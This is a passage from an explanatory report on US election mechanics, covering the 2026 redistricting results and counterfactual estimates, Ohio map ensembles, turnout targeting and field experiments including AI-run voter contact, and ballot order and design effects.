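| Missouri | 1 Republican | Map blocked for 2026 | New map not used |
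| California | 5 Democratic | 5 | +5 |
| Utah | 1 Democratic | 1 | +1 |

On these figures, Democrats won the contest over maps. They took all six of their own targets and lost only two of the 15 districts in use that Republicans had redrawn to win. Bisognano argues this most forcefully, calling the Republican effort an "utter and complete failure", but has a stake as president of the National Democratic Redistricting Committee, which fought the Republican maps. CNN's Aaron Blake, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), also concluded that the effort cost Republicans seats overall. His main example was North Carolina, where the new map spread Republicans too thin and Democrats flipped at least half a dozen of their seats.

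Republicans were losing ground everywhere, so a net loss of seats does not show that a map failed. In the returns that ABC News published beside Oppenheim's article, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas led 55% to 43%. Democrats won only about 14 of the state's 38 House seats. Although some voters surely split their tickets, the map almost certainly helped the Republicans who drew it.

### Recounting the election under the old maps

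Republicans won several more seats than they would have won in the same election under the 2024 maps, according to Rakich's analysis for Votebeat, a news site about how elections work. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida, while North Carolina's was "maybe" a dummymander. The *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), reached a similar conclusion, with North Carolina as the only state where the effort seemed to have backfired, and only barely.

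Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, shows how a simple version of this exercise works:

1. For each district on the new map, subtract the 2024 presidential margin from the 2026 House margin.
2. Take the median of these changes as the state's swing.
3. Add that swing to the 2024 presidential margin in each district on the old map, and count the winners.

In North Carolina the median change was about 17.4 points of margin, or 8.7 points of vote share. A swing of that size would defeat the ten-seat plan in the example and leave the nine-seat plan with almost nothing to spare. Trende's article gives these results, some of them provisional:

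| State | 2026 result on the new map | Estimate for the old map |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 10 Democrats, 4 Republicans | The same |
| Texas | Republicans won one target and lost two seats they held | Republicans lose those two seats and win no target |
| Tennessee | Republicans won one seat and lost another | Both seats stay with the parties that held them |
| California | Republicans fell from nine seats to about four | Republicans fall to five, or perhaps four |
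| Utah | 1 Democrat, 3 Republicans | Up to 3 Democrats, 1 Republican |

Under this method, even North Carolina's new map was not a dummymander, because the old map would have collapsed in the same way. Texas Republicans came out one seat ahead. In Utah, the court's map guaranteed Democrats one seat in Salt Lake City but may have lost them two others, because it made the remaining districts so heavily Republican that Republicans held them despite the swing. California's redraw, the Democrats' largest, may have added one seat or none to what they would have won anyway.

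Trende calls the method a rough heuristic, and its estimates can be off by a seat in either direction, which is about as large as most of the effects in the table. For example, applying the Texas swing mechanically to the old map predicts that Beth Van Duyne, a Republican, would have lost. Van Duyne actually won by nine points, and Trende thinks that margin would probably have been enough on the old map too. Trende, Rakich and the *Times* therefore disagree about very few seats in North Carolina.

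Even with perfect precinct data, recounting the 2026 votes under the old district lines would not fully show what the new maps changed, because the maps affected the votes themselves. Incumbents faced voters who did not know them, and stronger or weaker challengers might have entered under the old lines. Trende also mentions the argument that the *Callais* decision raised Black turnout in some states. A state-by-state recount would miss retaliation too, since California drew its map in response to Texas. An estimate of what the Texas map won for Republicans nationally should subtract any seats they lost because of California's map.

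The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The old maps were not neutral, and North Carolina's already had ten Republican seats out of 14. Even if the new map did no worse than the old one, it may not have been a good choice for the party, because a map with nine safer seats might have done better than both. Trende accepts this objection. The *Times* compared the results with party-blind maps and estimated that Democrats would have won nearly 20 more districts under those maps in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Republicans can therefore appear to have lost by their redraw, broken even or gained greatly, depending on whether the results are compared with their targets, their old maps or neutral ones.

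One election is also weak evidence of how a map will perform in later ones. A wave year is the hardest test for a map with thin margins, and these maps can remain in force through 2030 unless a state redraws again or a court intervenes. Law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos told Axios before the election that in a tighter year, such as 2028, a narrow Democratic lead in the national vote "would almost certainly cost them the House".

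### Ohio's map in an ensemble

For Ohio, an ensemble provides a baseline that does not depend on earlier gerrymanders. In October 2025 a mostly Republican commission unanimously adopted the state's third congressional map since the 2020 census. The state's Supreme Court had ruled that the first two unduly favoured Republicans, though the second was still used in the 2022 and 2024 elections. According to Bisognano, Democrats accepted the third as a compromise to avoid something worse.

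*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) compared all three maps with 20,000 sampled plans. Ohio is hard to sample because its constitution requires that 65 of its 88 counties stay whole and limits how mapmakers may divide the others and the larger cities. A version of ReCom designed for such rules gave different results from different starting points, so the researchers used *Cycle Walk*, a newer algorithm that mixes large and small changes to a plan. They set it to favour plans that kept counties and cities together, then discarded every plan that broke a county rule. Under the settings for the 2025 map, fewer than 1% of the plans they checked met the county rules.

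They also had to avoid attributing to politics any differences that came from other goals. In their first ensemble, which followed only the minimum legal rules, every plan split at least ten municipalities, while the official maps split at most eight, evidently because the commission had tried to keep towns together. They therefore adjusted the weights until the sampled plans matched the 2025 map on municipal splits and compactness, and only then looked at votes. They applied the votes from 31 statewide elections held from 2016 to 2026 to each plan, keeping each precinct's votes fixed.

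| Statewide election | Democratic two-party share | Democratic seats on the 2025 map | Most common number in the ensemble | Proportional share of 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, 2018 | 47.92% | 3 | 7 | 7.2 |
| US Senate, 2026 | 52.64% | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Governor, 2026 | 54.20% | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

In the year Democrats narrowly lost, the official map gave them four fewer seats than a typical plan. Their vote share in the 2026 Senate race was less than five points higher, and they gained five seats on the official map and one in the typical plan. At 54% of the vote, the official map gave them one more seat than a typical plan. That extra seat, their tenth, came from a district that leaned Republican in the median sampled plan but was just over 50% Democratic on the official map, where the mapmakers had left the Republican share unusually low.

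In all three official maps, the two most Democratic districts were more Democratic than in 90% to 95% of sampled plans, which suggests packing. Republican voters were unusually numerous in the third, fourth and fifth most Democratic districts, where they could keep Democrats just short of a majority. On the 2025 map, this concentration was higher than in 99% of sampled plans in every election held before 2026, and the results of all those elections were available to the mapmakers.

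Another test compared how many seats the map would give each party for the same share of the vote, such as 53%. Averaged over the elections, only 4 of the 20,000 sampled plans were more lopsided than the 2025 map.

Herschlag and colleagues conclude that the map looks designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats. In November it elected seven Republicans and eight Democrats. They think this was more likely a Republican gerrymander overcome by a large swing than a map fair enough to respond to voters, and the gap in the 2018 governor's race supports them. The map also behaved partly like a dummymander, because at 54% it would have given Republicans one seat fewer than a typical plan.

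The 2026 figures are estimates. By November 21 the researchers had official precinct returns for 55 counties, unofficial returns for 20 and only countywide totals for the other 13, and they had to fit the votes to 2020 precinct boundaries. Their finding of partisan advantage does not depend on those estimates, since it rests mainly on earlier elections. But it relies on inferences about the commission's other goals, which the researchers drew from its maps because the commission never published those goals. Two further ensembles, one tuned to the earlier maps and another that kept more towns whole, gave similar electoral results.

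The study also examined 104 plans that members of the public had sent to the commission. Their median was close to the ensemble in most districts, but Carson Spreeman's plan took the gamble in the ten-district example almost to its limit. It would have elected 15 Republicans based on the 2020 presidential vote and 15 Democrats based on the estimated 2026 vote for governor.

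## Choosing which voters to turn out

District maps determine how votes translate into seats, and turnout work changes who votes. In the last weeks of a race, campaigns mostly shift from changing minds to getting their supporters to vote, but they have the money and volunteers to reach only some of them. Small gains in turnout can matter in close races. In *Why Voter Mobilization Matters*, Green and Gerber (2019) count nine House districts in 2018 with a margin below 1% and ten more with a margin below 2%.

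### Voter files, support scores and turnout scores

Campaigns start from the *voter file*, a state's list of registered voters. It shows which elections each person voted in but not whom they voted for, and only some states record each voter's party. Companies such as Catalist merge these files with consumer records. Catalist's database covers nearly every eligible voter in the country and adds estimates of race and income, according to *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2015).

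Because ballots are secret, a campaign has to predict whom each person supports. It typically surveys a sample of voters, fits a model that links their answers to the data in the file, and applies the model to everyone else. The result is a *support score*, the estimated chance that a person backs the campaign's side. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign calculated an "Obama Support Score" from demographic data, consumer data and its own conversations with voters, then focused its turnout work on people with high scores.

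Enos and Fowler built a cruder score for their research. In states that record party, they gave registered Democrats a 1, Republicans a 0 and everyone else 0.5, then averaged the numbers for each combination of race, gender and income. The averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.84, but most people were near the middle.

A *turnout score* estimates how likely a person is to vote, based mainly on which past elections they voted in. A common rule of thumb is to contact people with high support scores and middling turnout scores, since some supporters will vote anyway and others almost never will. But the rule gives only a rough guess of how much contacting someone would change their chance of voting.

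### Predicting the change a contact causes

*Uplift modelling* tries to predict that change directly:

1. The campaign takes a random sample of the voter file, splits it at random and contacts only one half.
2. After the election, it checks public records to see who voted.
3. A model compares contacted and uncontacted people of the same type and estimates how much the contact raised turnout for each type.
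4. In the next election, the campaign uses those estimates to rank everyone in the file.

Nobody can observe how contact changes one person's turnout, because that person either received it or didn't, so the method needs very large samples. If about half of people vote, comparing 20,000 contacted people with 20,000 others gives a standard error of half a percentage point. A true effect of one point would barely stand out from chance. To get the same precision for each of ten types of voter, a campaign would need 400,000 people.

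The value of a contact also depends on whom the extra voters support. If a contact raises the chance of voting by some effect, and s is the chance that the person supports the campaign's side, then

net votes per contact = effect × s − effect × (1 − s) = effect × (2s − 1)

Suppose a contact raises turnout by 4 percentage points. Among 1,000 people with s = 0.9, it produces 40 extra voters, 36 for the campaign and 4 for its opponent, a net gain of 32. Among 1,000 people with s = 0.6, it also produces 40 extra voters, but they split 24 to 16, a net gain of 8. At s = 0.5 the net gain is zero, and below that the contact helps the opponent.

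The next table applies the formula to five hypothetical types of voter.

| Type of voter | Support score | Chance of voting without and with a contact | Net votes per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal supporter who always votes | 0.95 | 97% and 97.5% | 4.5 |
| Supporter who sometimes votes | 0.9 | 50% and 54% | 32 |
| Supporter who rarely votes | 0.9 | 8% and 9% | 8 |
| Leaning supporter who sometimes votes | 0.6 | 50% and 54% | 8 |
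| Leaning opponent who sometimes votes | 0.3 | 50% and 54% | −16 |

A campaign that ranked people by support score alone would start with loyal voters, even though it gains less from contacting them than from contacting any other group of supporters. The formula assumes that contact changes only whether people vote, and that the people whose turnout changes support the campaign as often as the rest of their group. *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* (Grimmer and Hersh, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to voting rules.

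### What randomized experiments have found

Researchers once estimated the effect of campaign contact from surveys, and an influential study found that it raised turnout by about ten points. But campaigns often contact people who were likely to vote anyway, and people misremember who contacted them. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2017) describes how randomized experiments avoid both problems. Researchers randomly choose which people on a list to contact, then use official records to find out who voted. Turnout measured from these records is called *validated* turnout.

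In Gerber and Green's first turnout experiment, in New Haven in 1998, face-to-face visits raised turnout by 8 percentage points among people who answered the door. Each piece of mail added about half a point, and calls from a commercial phone bank added nothing. Many later experiments found smaller effects for visits. Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalysed the 240 American experiments in Green and Gerber's 2019 review. Door-to-door contact added about 4 points overall, with 4.58 points in primaries, local contests and other low-interest elections and 3.05 points in general elections with House races.

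These figures apply only to people whom canvassers reached. Canvassers usually reach 25% to 30% of the people on their list, so a campaign has to try to reach 3,300 to 4,000 people to have 1,000 conversations. Volunteer callers reach 10% to 12%, and professional phone centres reached 6% in 2018. The table multiplies Mann and Haenschen's effects by these rates. Experiments on mail and texts measure the effect on the whole list, so those effects need no adjustment. Social-pressure mail reminds people that others can find out whether they voted.

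| Contact | Extra voters per 1,000 people on the list, low-interest election | Extra voters per 1,000 people on the list, general election |
|---|---|---|
| Door-to-door visit | 11 to 14 | 8 to 9 |
| Volunteer phone call | 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Paid phone call | 1 | Under 1 |
| Social-pressure mail | 25 | 14 |
| Other mail | 5 | 3 |
| Text from an unfamiliar sender | 6 | 2 |

Some of these estimates rest on very few experiments, such as the five on social-pressure mail in general elections. Many of the canvassing and phone experiments are also old, and people have since become harder to reach.

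The best-known test of social pressure took place before Michigan's August 2006 primary. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, sent four different mailings to 20,000 households each and nothing to 100,000 others. A reminder of civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, a letter listing the household's own voting record by 4.9 points, and one that also listed the neighbours' records by 8.1 points.

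The last letter outraged some recipients, which gives a candidate good reason not to send it. A version of the household letter that replaced the appeal to civic duty with a partisan message did not increase turnout. The neighbours' letter had less effect in a very high-turnout election for governor of Wisconsin, where it raised turnout by one point overall and by three points among people with a 30% chance of voting.

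Large early results have often shrunk in this way. In 1984, researchers found that asking college students whether they expected to vote raised their turnout by 23 percentage points, but the sample had only 60 people. Later studies found effects between zero and about two points. A campaign that tests many messages on small samples and keeps the apparent winner should likewise expect that message to have a smaller effect than the test showed.

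### A whole presidential campaign

Most experiments measure the effect of a single contact, but a voter in a battleground state may receive dozens. Enos and Fowler estimated the combined effect of these contacts in 2012 by comparing people in the same television market but different states. The Denver market, for example, includes parts of Colorado and Wyoming. Viewers in both states saw the same news and advertisements, but the presidential campaigns worked hard to turn out voters in Colorado and made virtually no effort in Wyoming.

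Campaigns raised turnout by an estimated 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states, which amounts to about 2.6 million extra voters nationwide. The effect was more than ten points among the people who looked most partisan. The gain rose roughly in proportion to the number of contacts, with no sign of diminishing returns.

Internal records from Mitt Romney's campaign allow a rough check of Enos and Fowler's estimate. In Nevada, the campaign attempted about five phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and half a door knock per eligible voter. Enos and Fowler cite average effects per attempt of 0.4 percentage points for calls, 0.7 for mail and 1.0 for door knocks, which add up to about three points. If Obama's campaign made a similar effort, the total is about six, close to their estimate. But Mann and Haenschen's figures for general elections imply only about two to four points.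 Either the combined effect of many contacts is larger than single experiments suggest, or something else raised turnout in battleground states.

Enos and Fowler found little sign that living in a battleground state in itself motivated people to vote. Residents on both sides of the state lines had voted at similar rates in 2010, and in early 2012 those in battleground states were no more interested in politics and no more likely to plan to vote. These checks cannot rule out that interest grew during the autumn without any contact from the campaigns.

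### Which groups respond

Enos, Fowler and the political scientist Lynn Vavreck pooled 24 turnout experiments covering 1.2 million voters and estimated each person's likelihood of voting from demographic characteristics. Contacts worked better on people who were already more likely to vote (Enos and Fowler, 2014, *Get Out the Vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout*). Those people were generally older, whiter and wealthier, so on average the experiments widened the turnout gap between them and everyone else. The Michigan neighbours' letter raised turnout by about two percentage points among the people least likely to vote and by nearly 12 among the most likely.

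Uplift models are built to find this kind of variation. A program told to maximize net votes per dollar would tend to send contacts to groups that already vote more, even if nobody wanted to widen the turnout gap. Campaigns already contact poor people less often than rich people, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes that difference as large and growing. Mapmakers can also exploit unequal turnout, because districts must have equal populations but need not have equal numbers of voters.

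However, the pattern depends partly on the election. In a low-profile local contest, habitual voters may need only a reminder, so contacting them has the most effect. In a presidential race they vote anyway, and campaigns can mainly influence the turnout of more casual voters. An uplift model trained on a primary could therefore pick the wrong people to contact in November.

### Thin data, crowded contests and opponents

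Voter files contain the least information about the people a campaign might most want to add. Someone who has never voted has no voting history, and someone who moved may have an old address and phone number. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw sent one text to inactive voters in Ohio using phone numbers from a data broker. About 5% of recipients updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who weren't texted. A campaign can therefore reach some of these people, though updating their registration doesn't mean they voted.

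Contacts also have less effect in the contests where campaigns most want extra votes. Mann and Haenschen found effects 33% to 76% smaller in general elections than in low-interest ones. One reason is that everyone in a contested state hears from several groups, so an experiment there measures only the effect of one more contact. Only 40 of the 240 experiments took place in presidential years, and 16 of those tested ordinary mail, which had an average effect of 0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

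Finally, opposing campaigns respond by turning out their own voters. In 2012 the estimated effect on turnout was 11.3 percentage points among the most Republican-looking voters and 10.8 among the most Democratic-looking ones. Enos and Fowler (2014), in *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game*, conclude that Obama's campaign, famous for its use of data, turned out its supporters no better than Romney's did. Aaron Strauss used similar data but adjusted for Catalist's turnout scores, and he found smaller effects overall and a notable difference between the campaigns. Enos and Fowler argue that those scores already differed between targeted and untargeted states and so biased the comparison. If better targeting did give Obama an advantage, it was small enough that researchers disagree about whether it existed.

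### AI-run texts, calls and chats

AI could make turnout work more effective by holding personal conversations with many voters. Green and Gerber found that more personal contact raises turnout more but is harder to carry out at scale. In *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, Mann (2020) points out that chatbots do not fit neatly into this pattern, because a conversation with a computer is impersonal by definition but imitates a personal one.

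No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured validated turnout after AI-run calls, texts or chats. The closest studies asked people whether they had voted or would vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot about the November 2024 ballot measures and others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people reported voting. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used a chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote, though many people who say they will vote do not.

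AI can get people to take other political actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. A chat of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in the other. They also gave more to the charity behind the petition. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so it resembles turnout work more than persuasion.

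But signing a petition takes a minute at the end of a paid survey, while voting may require a trip days or weeks later. The chats that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so a chat's effect on opinions does not predict its effect on signing. Neither the petition results nor evidence that AI persuades people or raises donations shows how many people AI would get to vote.

Reaching people outside a paid survey is also difficult. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters and offered to pay them to use an AI chat platform. Only 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a liberal group's AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public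 Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). One vendor told NPR that its reply rate was higher, at 5% to 10%, and that 10% to 20% of the people who replied exchanged at least ten messages.

If each Wisconsin conversation had raised turnout by 20 points, as much as the chats raised petition signing, the 10,000 conversations would have produced about 2,000 extra voters, or 0.18% of the people texted. An ordinary text message does about as well, adding 0.25 points in the 2018 midterms (Northeastern Global News, *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, 2026). The Wisconsin group also targeted undecided voters, for whom s is close to 0.5, so extra turnout among them would have gained its candidate almost nothing, and its texts could help only by changing minds.

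The political scientist Michael Tesler expects a "real benefit" for turnout work if AI improves the targeting of individual voters, according to UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026). The 2012 results are a reason to expect a modest benefit, at least when both sides have similar tools.

The experiment campaigns use to test door knocking would work just as well for AI texting. A campaign would text a random part of its list, leave the rest alone and compare the two groups' turnout in the voter file after the election. Campaigns that used AI texting in the 2026 midterms can still measure its effect if they left out a random group beforehand. If they texted everyone, they can only compare people who replied with people who did not, and those who replied were probably already more likely to vote.

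## Ballot layout and candidate order

Ballot layout can affect results in three ways. Some voters pick the first name on a list because it is first, some mean to vote for one candidate but mark another, and others miss a contest and leave it blank.

### The advantage of first place

States most often order candidates by lottery or by party, according to the MIT Election Lab, while some use the alphabet, incumbency or filing order. Many of these rules make the advantage of being listed first hard to measure. For example, if a state puts incumbents at the top, the first candidate will usually win for reasons unrelated to ballot position. The best evidence therefore comes from places that draw the order at random, or rotate it so that each candidate comes first in some areas.

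California has both randomized and rotated candidate order since 1975, when its Supreme Court ended the practice of putting incumbents first. For each election, officials seal the 26 letters in identical capsules and draw them at random, and the drawn order replaces the ordinary alphabet for listing candidates. In statewide contests, the order also rotates through the 80 Assembly districts, with the top name in one district moving to the bottom in the next.

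*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this system to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table shows candidates' average gain in percentage points in districts where they were listed first.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
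| Minor parties | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| No party | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The two major-party estimates for general elections have standard errors of about half a point, so they are consistent with no effect or with a gain of up to about one point. In primaries, the gain was large enough that candidate order might have changed the winner in 7 of 59 races.

Ho and Imai attribute the difference to the effort of choosing. Voters read down the list until looking at another name no longer seems worth the trouble. In a general election for governor, most voters already know whom they want, and party labels tell the rest most of what they need. Labels don't help in a primary, where every candidate has the same one, or in a nonpartisan contest, which has no labels and where voters may never have heard of any of the candidates.

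By contrast, an earlier study estimated that being listed first rather than last gave George W. Bush 9.5 more points in California in 2000. Ho and Imai attribute this result to the way the state rotates names. A single draw set the whole sequence, so with seven candidates on the ballot, Bush was listed first in every seventh district. The state numbers its districts from north to south, and the ones where Bush was listed first happened to have more registered Republicans. Ballot order could not have caused that difference, because voters had registered before the ballot was set. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other positions instead of only the last, the estimate fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, still cites the larger figure.

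A result from Wyoming is harder to reconcile with a near-zero effect. The economist Darren Grant examined nearly five decades of general elections there and found that listing the prevailing party first raised its candidates' vote share by at least two points, according to the MIT Election Lab. Because this rule gives first place to a party that is already doing well, researchers have to separate the effect of the order from the party's popularity. California's lottery avoids that problem when researchers combine many elections, but the California races were all statewide, while Wyoming's may have included offices that voters knew less about.

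### Primaries and local contests

New York City rotated the order of names by precinct in its 1998 Democratic primary, and a typical precinct had about 80 voters. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found that the first ballot position won more than its proportional share of the vote in 71 of 79 contests. The advantage was about two points in the races for governor and other statewide offices and almost four in contests for obscure party posts. Most local contests were too small to give a clear result individually, but across all of them the first position received 47.9% of the vote, compared with the 45.4% expected if position made no difference.

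In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winner's margin. One was a race for the US House that Anthony Weiner won by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113. Weiner beat Melinda Katz by 3,729 to 3,110 on the ballots that listed him first, and Katz won by 3,575 to 3,282 on the ballots that listed her first. Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have won if she had been listed first throughout the district. They had a personal interest in the question, since their research began as support for a lawsuit over ballot order by Koppell's father, who was also a candidate in that primary. But the vote counts are public, and the pattern matches California's primaries.

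California does not rotate names in local contests, so one candidate is listed first on every ballot. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, studied 7,846 elections for city councils and school and college boards between 1995 and 2008. With no order effect, first-listed candidates would have won 50.3% of the time, which is high because many of these elections fill several seats. They actually won 55.1%. The 4.8-point difference means that being listed first turned a loss into a win for about one in 20 of these candidates, or about one in ten of those who would otherwise have lost.

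Meredith and Salant's results also show that the advantage of being listed first does not come only from voters who choose the first acceptable names they read. When a contest fills two or three seats, such voters still have a vote left after choosing the first candidate, so the second candidate should do just as well. But first-listed candidates won 6.9 percentage points more often than second-listed candidates. Winners who had been listed first were also more likely to lose the next election, which suggests that some of them were weaker candidates.

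In *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, Grant (2017) found larger effects in Texas, where candidate order differs from county to county. Using 24 statewide primary and runoff contests from 2014, Grant estimated that being listed first was worth up to ten points in judicial races. Part of the difference from other studies arises because Grant compares the first position with the last. In the Republican primary for comptroller, for example, the gain was 2.9 points over the last position but only about 2.4 over the average of the other three positions, which is close to Koppell and Steen's figures. Ballot order decided the winner in one of the 24 contests.

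The advantage of being listed first also depends on who the candidate is. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, extended the California data to 29,076 local elections through 2021. First place raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points and a white man's by just under 2.5. Freeder and colleagues argue that voters who know little about a contest tend to overlook candidates from marginalized groups, so these candidates gain more from a position that draws attention. Non-white candidates gained most in Republican areas, perhaps because first place helps them overcome stereotypes, or because they already do so well in Democratic areas that they have less to gain there.

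A party, though, would gain less from choosing the candidate order than these figures suggest. The clearest gains are in primaries, where being listed first helps one member of a party against another, and in low-profile local contests. In a prominent general election, a party that put its candidate first would probably gain one percentage point at most.

### The butterfly ballot

The best-known case of votes going to the wrong candidate comes from Palm Beach County, Florida, in the 2000 presidential election. Its ballot listed the candidates on two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. The top of the ballot worked like this:

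```
Left page                 Hole     Right page
George W. Bush    ---->    1
                           2  <----  Pat Buchanan
Al Gore           ---->    3
```

Gore was the second name on the left page, but the second hole belonged to Buchanan, a minor-party candidate. Thousands of voters chose a candidate they had not intended to. They made up less than 1% of the county's Democratic voters, but Bush's official margin in Florida was only 537 votes. The mistakes mattered because most of them took votes from Gore. Bush's name was first on the left page and his hole was first on the ballot, so his supporters were much less likely to make the same mistake.

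### Party order in North Carolina judicial races

A less visible design problem can cause far more mistakes but hardly change the result. From 2004 to 2016, North Carolina's general-election ballots printed party labels beside presidential candidates but left them off some statewide judicial contests. A Democrat who saw the Democratic presidential candidate listed first might assume that the first judicial candidate was also a Democrat, and so vote for the Republican by mistake when the order differed.

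*Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) begins with North Carolina's 2016 Supreme Court race, which had no party labels on the ballot. Donald Trump was listed first for president. Michael Morgan, the judge Democrats endorsed, was listed ahead of the Republican incumbent, Robert Edmunds, because officials had drawn the letter H to start the alphabetical order. Morgan carried 52 of the 76 counties that Trump won. In five Court of Appeals races on the same ballot, which had party labels, every Republican carried at least 87% of Trump's counties. Some voters may have taken Morgan for the Republican because he was listed first, as Trump was. He may also have gained from first place itself, and one race is not enough to separate the two effects.

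To isolate the effect of party order, Arlotto and colleagues compared 13 judicial races without party labels. Six had what they call a flip, meaning the party order differed from that of the presidential contest. The rules for ordering names made flips close to random. The researchers had only precinct totals, in which mistakes by Democrats and Republicans partly cancel out, so they estimated how the effect of a flip changed with a precinct's presidential vote. They then extended the curve to an imaginary precinct where everyone backed the same party. With no opposing voters to offset the mistakes, the share of the vote that party lost would equal its supporters' error rate.

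The resulting error rate was 12.0% for Democratic partisan voters and 15.4% for Republican ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 voters who always want their own party's judge.

| Voters | Votes for the wrong judge | Result after a flip | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Democrats, 500 Republicans | 137 | 517 to 483 for the Democrat | 1.7 points to the Democrat |
| 400 Democrats, 600 Republicans | 140 | 556 to 444 for the Republican | 4.4 points to the Democrat |
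| 600 Democrats, 400 Republicans | 134 | 590 to 410 for the Democrat | 1.0 point to the Republican |

About one vote in seven goes to a judge the voter did not want. The net shift is much smaller because most of these errors cancel out. If both parties' supporters made mistakes at the same rate, a flip would narrow the winner's lead but never reverse it. In the table, the Democrat wins the tied race only because the Republican error rate is higher, but Arlotto and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates. They also found no significant net effect where the presidential vote was evenly split. Anyone who arranged a flip to win a close race would therefore be relying on a difference in error rates that even this study could not confirm.

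The error rates are uncertain. Each has a margin of error of seven or eight points, and the Republican rate is 4.2% in a simple regression but 10.9% and 15.4% in the more elaborate models. The evidence that missing party labels caused the mistakes is stronger. In 17 later races that printed the labels, the order still differed from the presidential contest about half the time, but the effect disappeared.

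### Missed contests in Broward County

In Florida's 2018 Senate race, Rick Scott, the Republican governor, beat Bill Nelson, the Democratic incumbent, by about 10,000 votes. Broward County had ignored federal guidelines by placing the race at the bottom of the ballot's first column, below the voting instructions. Morse, Herron and colleagues (2024), in *Election Administration Harms and Ballot Design*, estimate that this layout led roughly 25,000 people to leave the contest blank.

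The number of missing votes was two and a half times the margin, and Broward is heavily Democratic, so critics said the ballot had cost Nelson his seat. But most of those votes would have cancelled one another out. By the same formula as for turnout work, winning a share s of them would have given Nelson a net gain of

25,000 × (2s − 1)

To gain a net 10,000 votes, Nelson needed at least 70% of the 25,000 missing votes, or 17,500 to Scott's 7,500. With 60%, he would have gained only 5,000 and still lost.

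Morse and colleagues used individual ballot records and precinct results, and they conclude that the layout did not change the outcome. They also found that the extra undervotes came mostly from low-information voters, who probably have weaker party ties than the rest of the county. That would make it harder for Scott's opponent to reach a 70% share of the missing votes. A 60% share, however, would have overturned any Scott lead of less than 5,000. Morse and colleagues also count the harm to people who lost their vote and to public trust, which occurs regardless of who won.

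### Rotation and design standards

Randomizing the order once gives every candidate the same chance of being listed first, though whoever is listed first still gets the advantage. New Hampshire used to rotate names by precinct after a random draw, but it dropped the rotation for its 2008 presidential primaries. *Election by Lottery* (Miller, 2012) reports that officials drew the letter Z, so Democratic ballots throughout the state listed Joe Biden first, Hillary Clinton fourth and Barack Obama eighteenth out of 21 names.

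Rotating the order of names across ballots prevents an official or a lucky draw from giving one candidate the advantage of being listed first throughout a contest. With four candidates, each is first on about a quarter of the ballots, so the votes that go to whoever is listed first are spread across all four. Voters are still as likely to pick the top name, and Freeder and colleagues' results imply that some candidates gain more than others from being listed first.

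Under the voluntary federal guidelines for voting systems, a system must not introduce bias for or against any option in a contest. State law sets the order of names. Arizona, for example, rotates names in primaries, but in general elections it lists parties in each county by their vote there in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Rules on ballot order and party labeling*. The Center for Civic Design recommends that a state draw one random alphabet for all contests, add rotation where it can, and publish the order only after the deadline for candidates to file. It prefers a bingo cage or lottery machine to a computer program because observers can watch the draw. Drawing in public also makes it harder for an official to repeat the draw in private until a favoured order comes up.

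Rotation requires election offices to prepare and check more versions of the ballot, and a printed sample may not match the one a voter receives. Koppell and Steen suggest that electronic machines could change the order for each voter, which would make rotation much easier.

Rotation also doesn't stop voters from misidentifying candidates or missing contests. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, faced a challenger named Daniel J. Sullivan Jr. Alaska rotates candidate order, so the two names could appear next to each other on some ballots. To address the risk of confusion, officials printed the incumbent's party and the word "Incumbent" beside his name and neither beside the challenger's. Printed labels also solved the problem in North Carolina, where the legislature has required them in all statewide judicial contests since the 2016 election. The remedy for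 missed contests is to follow the layout guidelines that Broward ignored and to watch voters use a draft ballot before printing the final version.

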